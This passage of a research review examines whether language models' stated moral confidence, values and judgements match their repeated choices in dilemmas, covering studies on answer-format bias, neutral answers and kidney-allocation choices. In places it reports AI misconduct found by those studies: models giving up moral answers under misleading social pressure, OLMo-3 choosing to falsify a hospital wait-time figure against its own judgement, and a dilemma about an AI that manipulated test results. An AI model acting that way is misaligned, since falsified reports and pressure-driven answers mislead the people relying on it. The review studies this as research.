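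The averages were 0.043 for GPT-4.1, 0.055 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 0.093 for Qwen2.5 72B and 0.157 for DeepSeek V3. A single dissenting verdict among 15 gives 0.152, so DeepSeek's average is about what one dissent per post would produce. GPT-4.1's average is what one dissent on a little over a quarter of posts, and none on the rest, would produce. The low temperature again makes the models' verdicts look more consistent.

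### Confidence varies more between models than between dilemmas

Researchers who can see a model's token probabilities don't need to sample its answers. Kwon, Vecchietti and colleagues (2025), in *Dropouts in Confidence*, gave 32 open models dilemmas in which a self-driving car with failed brakes must hit one of two groups. The dilemmas were of nine kinds, such as young against old, people against pets, and swerving against staying on course, with 1,000 scenarios of each. The team started the model's reply with the word "Case" and recorded the probabilities that "1" or "2" would follow. They used these to calculate binary entropy and a confidence score, (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the probability of the more likely option. The score is 0.04 when *p* is 0.6 and 0.64 when *p* is 0.9.

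Confidence varied more between models than between kinds of dilemma. Most Gemma models were highly confident and Llama models tended to be less so, whatever the dilemma. In the Moral Machine experiment, a large survey of human answers to such dilemmas, respondents strongly preferred saving more lives but were much less settled on whether the car should swerve, whereas most models had similar confidence on both questions. Kwon and colleagues attribute the pattern mainly to architecture and training, which explains why models of the same family resemble each other better than the possibility that a model holds equally firm views on everything. A token probability of 0.95 from a Gemma model and 0.7 from a Llama model may therefore be weak evidence of which model has the stronger moral grounds for its choice.

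Kwon's team also tried to make the models less certain by randomly dropping 5% or 10% of their attention weights while they answered. At 10%, 24 of the 32 models moved closer to the human preferences. The paper attributes this to reduced overconfidence, but its entropy figures suggest that the models' choices came to depend more on the scenario, without the models becoming noticeably less sure about individual cases. The average entropy within a scenario, which measures indecision about a particular case, hardly changed, while the entropy of each model's average choice across scenarios rose. This can happen when a model that mostly favoured one option starts choosing differently in different cases but remains just as decisive in each.

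### Why a choice frequency is not a credence

A model might break a promise to a friend in 60% of runs when it answers with a neutral letter at temperature 1. If it replies with a single word and has a habit of saying "no" that doubles the odds of that answer, how often it breaks the promise will depend on the question and the temperature, even though its view of the promise stays the same.

| Question | Breaks the promise, temperature 1 | Breaks the promise, temperature 0.3 |
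|---|---|---|
| Choose a neutral letter | 60% | 79% |
| "Do you approve of breaking it?" ("yes" means break) | 43% | 28% |
| "Do you oppose breaking it?" ("no" means break) | 75% | 97% |

At temperature 1 with neutral letters, the odds of breaking the promise are 1.5 to 1, a probability of 60%. The model's habit of answering "no" halves those odds when "no" means keeping the promise and doubles them when "no" means breaking it. The lower temperature then makes the more likely option even more likely. A researcher who took these frequencies as credences would get anything from 0.28 to 0.97 for the same promise. Even the 60% isn't a credence, since it depends on the model's choice rule and on how heavily it weighs each mistake.

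Option order has a similar effect. In one ABHBench scenario, an android in a violent household can take the owner's gun. OpenAI's o3-mini took it in 64.4% of runs when that option came first and 39.0% when it came second. Averaging over both orders gives about 52% and hides this 25-point difference.

Changing the labels on the options can also change the answers. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' moral answers were highly sensitive to changes as small as replacing "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)". They concluded that earlier findings about models' moral judgements could not be upheld. Kwon and colleagues used the "Case" format in their main experiments. When they switched to "Option A/B", the benefit of dropout largely remained, but its size changed. For Llama 3.2 3B, dropout reduced the distance from human preferences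 by 0.28 with the "Case" format and by 0.11 with "Option A/B".

### How much "yes" and "no" matter

*Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared models with people in three studies. In the first, with 285 participants and 22 dilemmas, models favoured inaction over action more strongly than people did. The second, with 474 participants, found that most models, unlike people, also leaned towards answering "no", so their advice reversed when the wording of the question changed. The third, with 491 participants, found both biases in models on everyday dilemmas. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* reports that the human participants showed neither bias on these dilemmas.

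A model that leans towards "no" could be favouring the word itself, its place in the list, or rejection of whatever the question proposes. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) separated these possibilities using 1.35 million answers from ten recent models, tested in 23 configurations because some had several reasoning settings. Huang used 20 dilemmas at temperature 1 and asked both whether the model approved of a course of action and whether it opposed it. A model with a consistent view should give opposite answers to the two questions. Huang measured the bias as the probability that the model endorses the action when "yes" expresses endorsement, minus the probability when "no" does. The result is 0 for a consistent model and −1 for one that always says "no".

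Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning off scored −0.91 when "yes" was listed first, meaning it was 91 percentage points less likely to endorse an action when that required saying "yes". Huang's figures imply a score of −0.49 when "no" was listed first. The average of the two scores, −0.70, is the effect of the word, and half the difference between them, −0.21, is the effect of position, here a pull towards the last option. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the two effects are nearly equal, so they almost cancel when "no" is first, and a researcher who used only that order would have seen hardly any bias.

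| Configuration | Bias with "yes" first | Effect of the word | Effect of position | Pull towards affirming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, reasoning off | −0.91 | −0.70 | −0.21 | +0.04 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.74 | −0.40 | −0.33 | +0.03 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna, reasoning off | −0.08 | −0.03 | about −0.05 | +0.42 |

The last column comes from a separate test in which the letters A and B replaced "yes" and "no", and Huang varied which letter stood for which verdict. GPT-5.6-Luna tended to affirm whatever the question proposed, whether that was approving of an action or opposing it. Its yes-no bias is still close to zero, possibly because a tendency to affirm and a tendency to avoid the word "yes" offset each other. The model would therefore appear to be one of the least biased under the usual check, which is to ask the question both ways and compare the answers.

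Reasoning reduced some of these effects. It moved Sonnet 4.5's overall bias 0.70 closer to zero, and higher reasoning effort lowered Luna's pull towards affirming from 0.42 to 0.22. Every configuration had at least one effect whose 95% interval excluded zero, but Huang tested many effects without correcting for multiple comparisons, so some of the small ones are probably due to chance. Chance can't explain effects as large as those in the table, though the two Claude rows are based on incomplete sets of usable answers.

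Huang also asked the models to rate how acceptable each action was on 24 versions of a numerical scale. The difference between the two ratings, θ, runs from −1 to 1. Leaving aside the biases, Huang models the choices with the softmax rule, where θ is the difference between the options and 1/*s* is the sensitivity.

Although every model ran at temperature 1, the fitted values of *s* ranged from 0.03 to 0.95. If two models each rated breaking a promise 0.1 more acceptable than keeping it, the one with *s* = 0.03 would break it in 97% of runs and the one with *s* = 0.95 in 53%. A model can therefore choose the same option almost every time with only a very slight preference for it, though a rating of acceptability isn't a credence.

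The format of the question distorts choice frequencies most in dilemmas where θ is close to zero, which are also those where a careful agent would state a credence near 0.5. When a model rates one action much higher than the other, it picks that action whatever the wording.

Letting models answer in their own words removes much of the problem. Huang had models from two families classify 23,035 such answers, and both classifiers found a definite decision in 97.5% of them. Across dilemmas, the decisions had a median correlation of 0.87 with the acceptability ratings. So the models seem to have fairly stable moral leanings, which fixed answer formats can obscure.

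### Whether firm answers withstand a change of prompt

A unanimous answer that reflected high credence should usually survive morally irrelevant changes. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested this by rewriting the Reddit posts and counting how often the verdict flipped. Trivial edits, such as changing the weather, flipped 7.5% of verdicts, about as many as asking again without any edits. Retelling the same events from a different point of view flipped 24.3%. Asking for an explanation before the verdict flipped 22.8%, and moving the instructions to the system prompt flipped 22.5%. When the models received only the post and gave free advice, 55.0% of the verdicts differed. Part of this difference may be classification error, because two human annotators agreed on the category in only 66.1% of a sample of these replies.

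Entropy partly predicted which verdicts would flip after the posts were rewritten, with correlations ranging from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 to 0.49 for DeepSeek V3. The paper's abstract gives a higher range, 0.37 to 0.71, but the lower figures are safer to use because they come from an analysis that measured entropy and flips on separate samples. GPT-4.1's correlation may be low partly because its entropy was nearly always close to zero. In the fitted models, even a post with a normalised entropy of 0.05 had a 15 to 25% chance of a flip, compared with 35 to 55% at 0.4.

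In one post, a man questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea, which makes her anxious. Three of the four models initially blamed no one. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva then replaced his closing question with a statement that he didn't think he had done anything wrong. Three models now blamed him, although the events were unchanged.

Other changes to a scenario could justify a different answer. Sauter and Schirmer spelled out the benefits of breaking the rule, described the victims' distress, or replaced strangers with family. Models usually became 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to break the rule. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3 seldom split their choices between the options in the original scenarios, but often reversed their choices in the altered ones. In ABHBench, GPT-4.1 mini killed the android in 100% of runs of the text dilemma and in 0% when the same choice came with the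 game's images, dialogue and story. The added context may justify the reversal. But neither percentage can be taken as the model's credence that killing an android for information is right in general.

In *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, Kim and Flanigan (2026) used social pressure as a harder test. They asked nine models factual and moral questions with two options, then asked again with a note claiming that leading experts, or nearly all respondents, favoured one option. For the seven models with available token probabilities, they checked whether models were less likely to abandon answers they had been more confident in. The table gives the share of initially correct answers that models abandoned under strong misleading pressure. For moral questions, "correct" means matching the label in ETHICS, a standard set of moral test questions.

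| Token probability of the first answer | Factual answers abandoned | Moral answers abandoned |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | 57.7% | 19.6% |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 45.3% | 39.9% |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 39.5% | 46.8% |
| Above 0.9 | 19.3% | 41.2% |

Models gave way less often on factual questions as their confidence rose, but on moral questions they gave way about as often at a probability above 0.9 as at 0.5 to 0.7. Kim and Flanigan call this analysis exploratory, and across models the gap between moral and factual answers at high confidence wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.078). The figures pool all seven models, so one or two that were both very confident and easily swayed could account for much of the result on moral questions.

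The moral questions are another weakness. Before any pressure, models matched the labels on only 50.3% of them, which is what guessing would achieve. This undermines the paper's main conclusion, that models can't distinguish helpful moral pressure from harmful. If their answers are unrelated to the labels, they have no basis for making that distinction. The result on confidence is less vulnerable because it depends mainly on whether an answer changed. It suggests that a high token probability on a moral question may mean only that the model would give the same answer if asked again in the same way.

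## Moral studies that record both words and choices

Counting a model's choices shows how decisive it is, but not whether it would call itself decisive. A few moral studies also record the model's statements, such as a certainty score, a general principle or a judgement of what is right. These statements are seldom credences, which limits what each study can show about whether models choose in line with their stated confidence.

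### Firmness scores from 2024

In *Evaluating Moral Beliefs across LLMs through a Pluralistic Framework*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) gave four models 472 moral scenarios in Chinese. Each model had to choose between two options and rate the firmness of its choice as 1 (not very certain), 2 (generally certain) or 3 (extremely certain). The team ran the test three times and swapped the order of the options. Newer models have since replaced all four, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

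| Model | Score 1 | Score 2 | Score 3 | Same choice for a man and a woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGLM2-6B | 43% | 45% | 12% | 87% |
| Ernie-Bot-turbo | 0% | 97% | 3% | 96% |
| Gemini Pro | 0% | 11% | 89% | 92% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 48% | 52% | 96% |

The last column shows how often each model made the same choice in a separate test, where Liu's team rewrote the scenarios once with a man and once with a woman. Ernie kept its choice more often than Gemini Pro did, although it rarely rated itself extremely certain. If the scores meant the same thing for every model, Gemini Pro should have been the most consistent. Liu and colleagues suggest that the two Chinese models gave lower scores because Chinese culture emphasises moderation. With only two models on each side, differences in size or training could explain the scores just as well.

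Comparing answers within one model would be more informative. If GPT-3.5 Turbo repeated the choices it scored 3 more often than those it scored 2, the score would help predict its behaviour. The same test would be almost useless for Ernie, which gave nearly every choice the same score.

The debates in the study come closest to such a test. Each model defended its choice for two rounds against a model arguing for the other option, and then reconsidered. Liu and colleagues report that firmness affected whether a model changed its mind. But holding a position in an argument is different from choosing the same option in 20 new conversations. The scores also don't correspond to fixed points on the scale from 0 to 1, since "extremely certain" could mean 0.85 or 0.99.

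### Confidence without a choice

*Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* tested the model on 31 versions of the trolley problem, in which the user can save five people by causing the death of one. Fifteen versions varied the means, such as pulling a lever, bribing a bystander or lying to the conductor. The other 16 always used a lever and varied who the people were. The study recorded the model's stated confidence out of 10, and counted a verdict only if the reply clearly recommended an action.

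When the means varied, 11 of 15 replies recommended intervening and 4 made no definite choice. When the people varied, 8 of 16 recommended intervening, 7 made no definite choice, and one, about five wealthy people and one homeless person, recommended doing nothing. The following counts group all 31 confidence ratings by whether the model made a choice.

| Stated confidence | Replies with a definite choice | Replies without one |
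|---|---|---|
| 9 out of 10 | 9 | 0 |
| 8 out of 10 | 11 | 7 |
| 7 out of 10 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 out of 10 | 0 | 3 |

The ratings partly indicate whether the model made a choice. It always made one when it gave a 9 and never did when it gave a rating below 8. Ratings averaged 8.45 when it chose and 7.36 when it didn't. But it gave 8s in both cases, so an 8 alone doesn't show whether it chose.

It is also unclear what an 8 refers to when there is no choice. In the plain lever version, the model presented pulling the lever as "a common argument", left the decision to the reader's moral perspective and then rated its confidence at 8. When the one person was the user's sibling, it wrote that it was "not entirely confident in either option" and gave a 7. An 8 in such a reply could express any of these:

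- **A credence of 0.8 that pulling the lever is right.** An agent that minimises expected loss should then pull it, unless it considers wrongly pulling at least four times as bad as wrongly holding back.
- **Confidence that utilitarianism recommends pulling it.** This predicts nothing about the choice without a further credence in utilitarianism.
- **Confidence that the question has no single right answer.** This is compatible with either choice, or with none.
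- **Confidence that the reply is a good one.** The model could be sure that it had summarised the arguments fairly and have no view on the lever.

Only the first is a credence that can be compared directly with a choice. A researcher could rule out the others by asking the model how likely it is that pulling the lever is right, then requiring it to choose in a new conversation. Models usually do choose when required to. In *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models*, Neuman, Coleman and Shah (2025) posed five classic dilemmas to models including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. Their disclaimers often delayed a choice but rarely prevented one when the prompt explicitly demanded it.

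The Llama study is also limited because it kept only one reply per version, sampled at a temperature of 0.5. Attempts to collect more failed because the online service was too unstable. A model that recommends pulling the lever in 55% of runs and one that does so in every run could both have given the same reply, so the study does not measure how often a model makes each choice.

Single replies also make the two sets hard to compare. If both sets had the same true rate of reaching no choice, a difference at least as large as the one observed (4 of 15 versus 7 of 16) would arise by chance almost half the time. Much larger models may also use a confidence scale differently than a model with 8 billion parameters does.

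### General principles and concrete cases

Another way to compare words with choices is to ask a model whether it accepts a principle and then check whether it follows the principle in particular cases. In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) wrote 23 general questions, such as whether it is morally acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five. They asked each question in ten wordings and counted how often the model endorsed the principle. They then posed forced choices in concrete situations, changing one detail at a time, and counted how often the model chose the option that fitted the principle.

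Call the first share *p* and the second *q*. One measure of the gap is simply the distance between them. The other is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how poorly the general answers predict the concrete ones:

KL = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

Suppose a model approves of breaking a promise to prevent serious harm in 9 of 10 general wordings, but breaks it in only 6 of 10 concrete cases. Then *p* is 0.9, *q* is 0.6 and the distance is 0.3. With base-10 logarithms, which the paper's figures appear to use, the KL divergence is 0.6 × log(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 × log(0.4/0.1), or about 0.14. If *p* were 0.99 and *q* were 0.69, the distance would still be 0.3, but the divergence would be 0.35, because keeping the promise is less expected when the model almost always approves of breaking it.

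If *p* is exactly 1, a single exception makes the divergence infinite, and a model can easily give the same answer to all ten wordings. On one question about risk, GPT-4.1's distance was 1.000, so it went from always to never or the reverse. The formula gives infinity for this case, but the published value is 2.514, which must reflect some adjustment. Gemini 2.0 Flash has a distance of 0.312 and a divergence of 0.000 in another row, although the divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The distances are easier to interpret and probably safer to use.

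On the four questions about moral dilemmas, the average distance was 0.24 for GPT-4.1 and 0.42 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Gu and colleagues also tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet but left it out of the comparison because it gave neutral answers to an average of 84% of the general questions.

Some of the deviations are not clearly inconsistencies. GPT-4.1 agreed that sacrificing one life to save five is acceptable. It then chose to have a self-driving car swerve to hit one person instead of five, but not to hit two instead of five. Gu's team counted the second choice as a deviation from utilitarianism. But the model had been asked only about sacrificing one life for five, and someone can accept that without accepting every sacrifice that saves more lives than it takes.

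The share *p* is how often the model endorses a principle when it has to answer yes or no. Gu and colleagues call *p* a prior probability, but it is not a stated credence. The study therefore compares the model's choices on a general question with its choices on specific ones.

In *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025) asked models to rate how much they agreed with 56 values, such as equality, creativity and social power, in 132 settings that combined 12 countries with 11 topics. In a separate task, the models chose between an action that expressed the value and one that went against it. The researchers used eight prompts for each task and averaged the answers.

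Shen's team mainly used an F1 score to measure how well models' actions matched their stated values. GPT-4o mini scored 0.56 and GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.18. GPT-4o mini's statement and action conflicted in only 1,144 of 7,392 comparisons (15.5%). Its F1 score is probably low despite this because the team coded disagreement with a value as 1. In its usual form, F1 then ignores every case in which the model agreed with the value and acted on it. For example, a model that agreed and acted accordingly in 90 cases, disagreed and acted accordingly in 5, and contradicted itself in 5 would be consistent 95% of the time but have an F1 score of only 0.67.

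Some of the remaining conflicts may come from the actions themselves, which a language model wrote. People from the relevant cultures checked a sample of 90 actions and rated 88% as correct expressions of the intended value. One action meant to express social power is choosing the family's health care provider and making sure everyone follows the recommendation. A model could choose this action because it benefits the family's health, even if it places no value on power.

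Shen and colleagues also measured the distance between how strongly a model agrees with a value and what it chooses, with both on a scale from 0 to 1. A model that agrees with a value at 0.7 and always picks the matching action has a distance of 0.3. But an agent that always takes the option it favours should behave this way, so the measure counts decisiveness as a gap. Strength of agreement also isn't a credence, because it depends on how important the model considers the value as well as on how sure it is.

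The same data could support a better test that checks whether a model picks the matching action more often when it agrees with the value more strongly (monotonicity for endorsements). Related studies compare the order in which models rank values with the order their choices imply.

### Judging and acting in the same scenario

It is better to ask a model for its judgement and its choice in the same case, because a general principle may not fit a particular case. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) does this with crimes of varying severity, committed by people ranging from strangers to family members. Six models answered three questions about each case: whether it is right to report the crime, whether people do report it, and whether the model itself would. For every model, the median share of "yes" answers to the first question was above 0.9. The models' own decisions were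 closer to these judgements than to their predictions of what people do.

This is some evidence that moral judgements and hypothetical decisions go together. But the answers were only "yes" or "no", and "yes" meant reporting in both questions, so a habit of saying "yes" would make judgement and decision look more alike. Such a habit can't explain why the predictions about people were so much lower, because all three questions used the same format.

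*Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) comes closest to the comparison in the promise example. The study has 248 scenarios in which breaking a norm brings an advantage. In one, Dana works at a hospital where the average emergency wait is 38 minutes. The hospital gets a bonus if the average is below 30 minutes, and Dana's job depends on the bonus. The model first reads about Dana in the third person and judges which option is right. It answers nine times, eight with sampling and once at temperature 0. Then, in separate conversations, it takes Dana's place and chooses an option by replying with a single letter, 32 times at temperature 0.7. The small open model OLMo-3-7B-Instruct consistently judged that Dana should enter the true figure, but in Dana's place it chose to enter 29 minutes in 20 of 32 runs.

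OLMo-3 acted against its own judgement in most runs in 19% of the scenarios selected for analysis. This fell to 10% when Reblitz-Richardson removed the pressure from the same scenarios. The difference between matched pairs was 10 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 0 to 19. Token probabilities gave a clearer result. Under pressure, the model gave the norm-breaking option an average probability of 0.44 when acting and 0.26 when judging, compared with 0.28 and 0.16 without the pressure.

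Reblitz-Richardson looked separately at 67 scenarios in which OLMo-3 named the same option as right in all four wordings of the question. In these, the probability of the norm-breaking option fell from 0.26 to 0.18 when the model judged, but only from 0.44 to 0.41 when it acted. Firmer moral judgements seem to have had little effect on the model's behaviour.

The way the scenarios were selected partly explains this. The analysis included only scenarios in which OLMo-3 broke the norm in at least 15% of runs, so it excluded any in which a firm judgement kept the model from breaking the norm at all. The two measurements also differ because the model reasoned before judging but had to act immediately. Letting it reason about the stakes before acting brought its choices closer to its judgements.

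Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct also showed the gap, but the study detected none in Tulu 3, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct or GPT-OSS-20B. Tulu 3 starts from the same pretrained weights as the Llama model, so the difference between those two must come from later training.

Repeated runs matter when comparing what models say with what they choose. Reblitz-Richardson cites an earlier study by Strakhov and Claude (2025), in which 47.6% of 351 choices reversed when nine models moved from discussing a dilemma to acting in it. That study compared a single discussion answer with a single action answer, both at temperature 1, so some of the reversals could be variation that would also appear if the same question were asked twice.

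### What nobody has measured

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have asked a model for a numerical moral credence and then counted its repeated choices on the same question. Reblitz-Richardson records repeated choices and a judgement on the same case, but the model gives that judgement by choosing an option rather than stating a number.

Other studies cover only one side of the comparison, either a model's judgments or its choices. *BASIL* (2025), a study of sycophancy, uses the probability that an action is moral, for instance that Donald acts morally when he asks to borrow a friend's computer game. It examines how new evidence should change that probability, not how often a model would choose the action. *Beyond Sycophancy* collects repeated ratings of which option a model prefers, but no separate choices. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) measures choices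 precisely, by reading the probability of each option directly from the model's token probabilities. Adding a question about credence to this design would supply much of what is missing.

For a direct test, a researcher would first ask the model for its credence in a specific claim, such as "breaking this promise is right", with the facts of the case fixed. The researcher would repeat the question in several new conversations, because stated credences can also vary between runs. As a check, the researcher would ask for the credence that breaking the promise is *not* right, since the two numbers should add up to 1.

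The choices would come from separate conversations, so the model couldn't adjust its choice to fit a number it had just given. They would cover both option orders and several wordings, at a reported temperature. It takes about 80 runs for each question to reliably tell a choice frequency of 60% from one of 80%, and about 360 to tell 60% from 70%.

For recent models, adding questions would probably help more than adding runs, since another 100 runs add little if the first 100 were unanimous. The questions would need to elicit a wide range of credences, and the model would have to rate how bad each mistake would be. The same model would also need to answer factual questions in the same format. Otherwise, a mismatch between its stated confidence and its choices could come from how it uses numbers in general rather than how it handles moral questions.

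## What changes when models may answer "equal", "depends" or toss a coin

Because a forced choice can make a slight leaning look like a firm view, some researchers also let models give neutral answers. How well models' choices match their statements depends heavily on whether researchers allow neutral answers in the statements, the choices, both or neither.

### Ranking a model's values twice

Much of this evidence comes from AIRiskDilemmas, a set of 3,000 dilemmas. Chiu, Wang and colleagues built it for *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (2025) to compare the values models state with the values their choices imply. They took 16 values, such as truthfulness, privacy and care, from documents in which Anthropic and OpenAI describe how their models should behave. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the dilemmas and labelled the values that support each action. In one dilemma, an AI system discovers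 that another AI has manipulated its test results, but exposing this would halt trials that are helping terminally ill patients.

The stated ranking comes from asking a model which of two values matters more. The 1,200 questions cover every pair of values in both orders and in five wordings. A value's win rate is the share of its comparisons that it wins. The revealed ranking comes from the action the model chooses in each dilemma. Each choice counts as a win for the values that support the chosen action and a loss for those that support the other. These results determine each value's Elo rating, a score also used in chess, in which beating a highly rated opponent earns more points than beating a weak one.

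The two rankings are then compared by Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of values and d is the difference between a value's two ranks. The following example uses three values and invented scores.

| Value | Stated win rate | Stated rank | Elo rating | Revealed rank | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | 90% | 1 | 1,010 | 2 | 1 |
| Care | 45% | 2 | 930 | 3 | 1 |
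| Privacy | 15% | 3 | 1,060 | 1 | 4 |

The squared differences add up to 6, so ρ = 1 − 36/24 = −0.5. Because there are so few values, swapping truthfulness and privacy in the revealed ranking would reduce the sum to 2 and reverse the correlation to +0.5.

With all 16 values, the correlation between each model's ranking from its answers and its ranking from its choices was −0.115 for GPT-4o and −0.318 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both models ranked privacy 14th when asked about it and first in their choices. Two unrelated rankings of 16 items would have a correlation between about −0.5 and 0.5 in 95% of cases, so these results are better evidence that the two rankings are unrelated than that the models' choices are the opposite of their answers.

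Neither ranking contains credences. The revealed ranking can also mislead because several values can support the same action. For example, privacy can be counted as winning a dilemma in which only truthfulness influenced the model's choice.

### Adding neutral answers

*Mind the Gap* applied this method to 24 models at temperature 0. In the expanded version of the stated comparisons, a model could favour either value, give both equal weight, answer "depends", or answer that it could not decide. The expanded dilemmas offered similar answers. The study left neutral answers out of both rankings because keeping them would have produced many ties.

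| Stated comparisons | Choices in dilemmas | Correlation between the rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Forced | Forced | Varies widely; about 0.2 for LLaMA 3.1 405B |
| Expanded | Forced | Much higher for many models; about 0.7 for LLaMA 3.1 405B |
| Expanded | Expanded | Near zero or negative for many models |

In the stated comparisons, the models gave neutral answers 48.2% to 100% of the time, and they differed in which neutral answer they gave most often. Qwen 3 8B mostly answered "depends", while Gemma 3 4B answered "equal" about 70% of the time. In the dilemmas, the LLaMA models mostly still chose an action, but versions of Mistral 3 8B gave a neutral answer nearly every time.

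The format also affects whether more capable models look more consistent. For 16 models with a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, the rank correlation between capability and consistency was −0.2 when both parts were forced, 0.58 when only the statements were expanded, and −0.04 when both were expanded. Only the 0.58 was significant (p = 0.02), and the ordinary correlation for the same data was not (p = 0.11). This is weak evidence that more capable models act more consistently on their values.

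*Mind the Gap* also tested whether models would follow their stated rankings if told to. A system prompt listed the 16 values in the order given by the model's own answers and told the model always to favour the higher-ranked value. A few small models, including Ministral 3B and Gemma 3 4B, improved modestly. Many others matched their stated rankings less well than before, and Claude models consistently got worse. Shorter lists may work better. Andy Liu and colleagues (2025), cited in the study, found that a similar prompt improved alignment by about 23% with three values but only about 4% with six.

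This failure doesn't show that models ignore the values they state. If a model answered "depends" to most comparisons, it never gave a strict ranking, and the prompt imposed one based on the few comparisons it did decide. Even a model that followed the prompt perfectly might not reach a correlation of 1. Under the prompt, it compares only the highest-ranked value on each side, but its choice also raises the Elo ratings of the other values that support the chosen action.

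### Why dropping neutral answers changes the correlation

Part of the rise from 0.2 to 0.7 could occur without any change in how the model ranks values or acts. Suppose a model has a clear priority in six of ten comparisons and acts on it. In the other four it has no priority, so its forced answers depend on the wording of the question and match its choices half the time. On average, its statements and choices agree in eight of the ten comparisons. If it can answer "depends" to those four and the researcher drops them, agreement rises to six out of six.

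A researcher could measure this effect by dropping the same four comparisons from the forced answers. If agreement rose just as much, the selection of comparisons would explain the improvement. The wording may also have contributed. The forced version reproduced Chiu's protocol, with questions such as which value is more important to uphold. The expanded version asked which value should take priority when the two conflict, which is closer to what happens in a dilemma.

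Dropping neutral answers can have the opposite effect, because too few choices may remain. The study excluded models only if more than 99% of their answers were neutral. A model that answered neutrally in 98% of the dilemmas would leave 60 decisions from which to rank 16 values, which form 120 pairs.

A standard formula shows how both effects can come from the same model:

observed correlation ≈ true correlation × √(reliability of statements × reliability of choices)

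Reliability here means how well a ranking would agree with a second one obtained in the same way. Suppose the true correlation is 0.8. The reliabilities in this table are invented.

| Format | Reliability of statements | Reliability of choices | Observed correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both forced | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.42 |
| Only statements expanded | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.72 |
| Both expanded | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.24 |

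Unreliable rankings can push a positive correlation towards zero, and below it by chance, but they can't make it systematically negative. If the correlation really is negative for many models, there is probably another cause. For example, the dilemmas a model still decides may be unusual ones, in which its general priorities matter less than some detail of the case.

An experiment with people suggests that counting each neutral answer as half a win for each side, instead of dropping it, would also be misleading.

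### People toss the coin more often than models

In *Indecision Modeling* (2020), McElfresh, Chan and colleagues asked people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in age, alcohol consumption and number of dependent children. One group of 60 people had to choose a patient in each of 15 cases. Another group of 62 could also flip a coin, and did so in 275 of 930 answers (30%). In the table, the majority patient is the one with more votes in each case.

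| Group and treatment of coin flips | Votes for majority patients | Votes for minority patients | Majority share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced to choose | 751 | 149 | 83% |
| Coin allowed, flips dropped | 581 | 74 | 89% |
| Coin allowed, flips split equally | 718.5 | 211.5 | 77% |

Dropping the coin flips makes the majority larger than it is under a forced choice, and splitting them equally makes it smaller. If the two groups were otherwise alike, about 71% of the coin flips would have become votes for the majority patient under a forced choice. So people who preferred to flip a coin often had a leaning but didn't want to act on it.

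In one case, 35 of the 62 people who could flip a coin did so, yet 54 of the 60 who had to choose picked the same patient. McElfresh and colleagues saw this pattern repeatedly when the patients differed only by one drink a week. So people who are forced to choose can be nearly unanimous even if most people think the difference shouldn't decide the matter. The same could be true of a model that breaks its promise in 20 out of 20 runs.

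Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, gave 14 such cases to GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1 and other models, all since replaced by newer ones. Each model answered the whole series 60 times at temperature 1. When the models had to choose a patient, 0.2% to 6.2% of each model's answers differed from its own most common choice in that case. Among people, 17.3% of answers differed from the most common human choice. This comparison is a little unfair because it sets repeated answers from one model against single answers from many people, and one person who answered 60 times might be just as consistent.

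The coin avoids this problem, since people who choose it express their own indecision. The models still chose a patient almost every time when "Flip a coin" was an option. Of the models, Claude 3.5 Haiku chose the coin most often, but much less often than people did. Dickerson's team then replaced the coin with other neutral answers: that both patients deserve the kidney, that neither does, that they are too similar, or that the model needs more information. The wording made some difference for Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, but neutral answers remained rare.

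In the main experiment, the models could see their earlier answers. Without that history, some flipped the coin slightly more often, but did so predictably. Gemini 1.5 Pro flipped it every time in two of the cases where the patients differed only in how much they drank, and DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3 70B did so in one. So a model can choose the coin as consistently as any other answer, and how often it does so is weak evidence of how evenly balanced it finds a particular case. Raising the temperature to 2 made GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3 almost always flip the coin, but much of their output was then gibberish.

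Dickerson and colleagues also fine-tuned four open models on 3,960 human decisions. None had chosen the coin before, and all did so often afterwards. But more than 60% of their coin flips were in cases where the person had chosen a patient, and they didn't flip in more than 75% of the cases where the person had. The team concludes that the models didn't learn when indecision is appropriate. That may be too harsh, because the prompts didn't identify the person whose decision the model had to predict. If people flip the coin in 30% of cases and differ in when they do it, a model that flips in random cases will be wrong about 70% of its flips.

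### Why one study finds so much neutrality and the other so little

The choice of models can't fully explain the difference, because Gemma 3 4B was tested in both studies. It often answered "equal" in *Mind the Gap* but never flipped the coin in the kidney study before fine-tuning. Temperature probably isn't the main reason either. When Dickerson's team lowered it to 0, the four models that had never flipped a coin still didn't.

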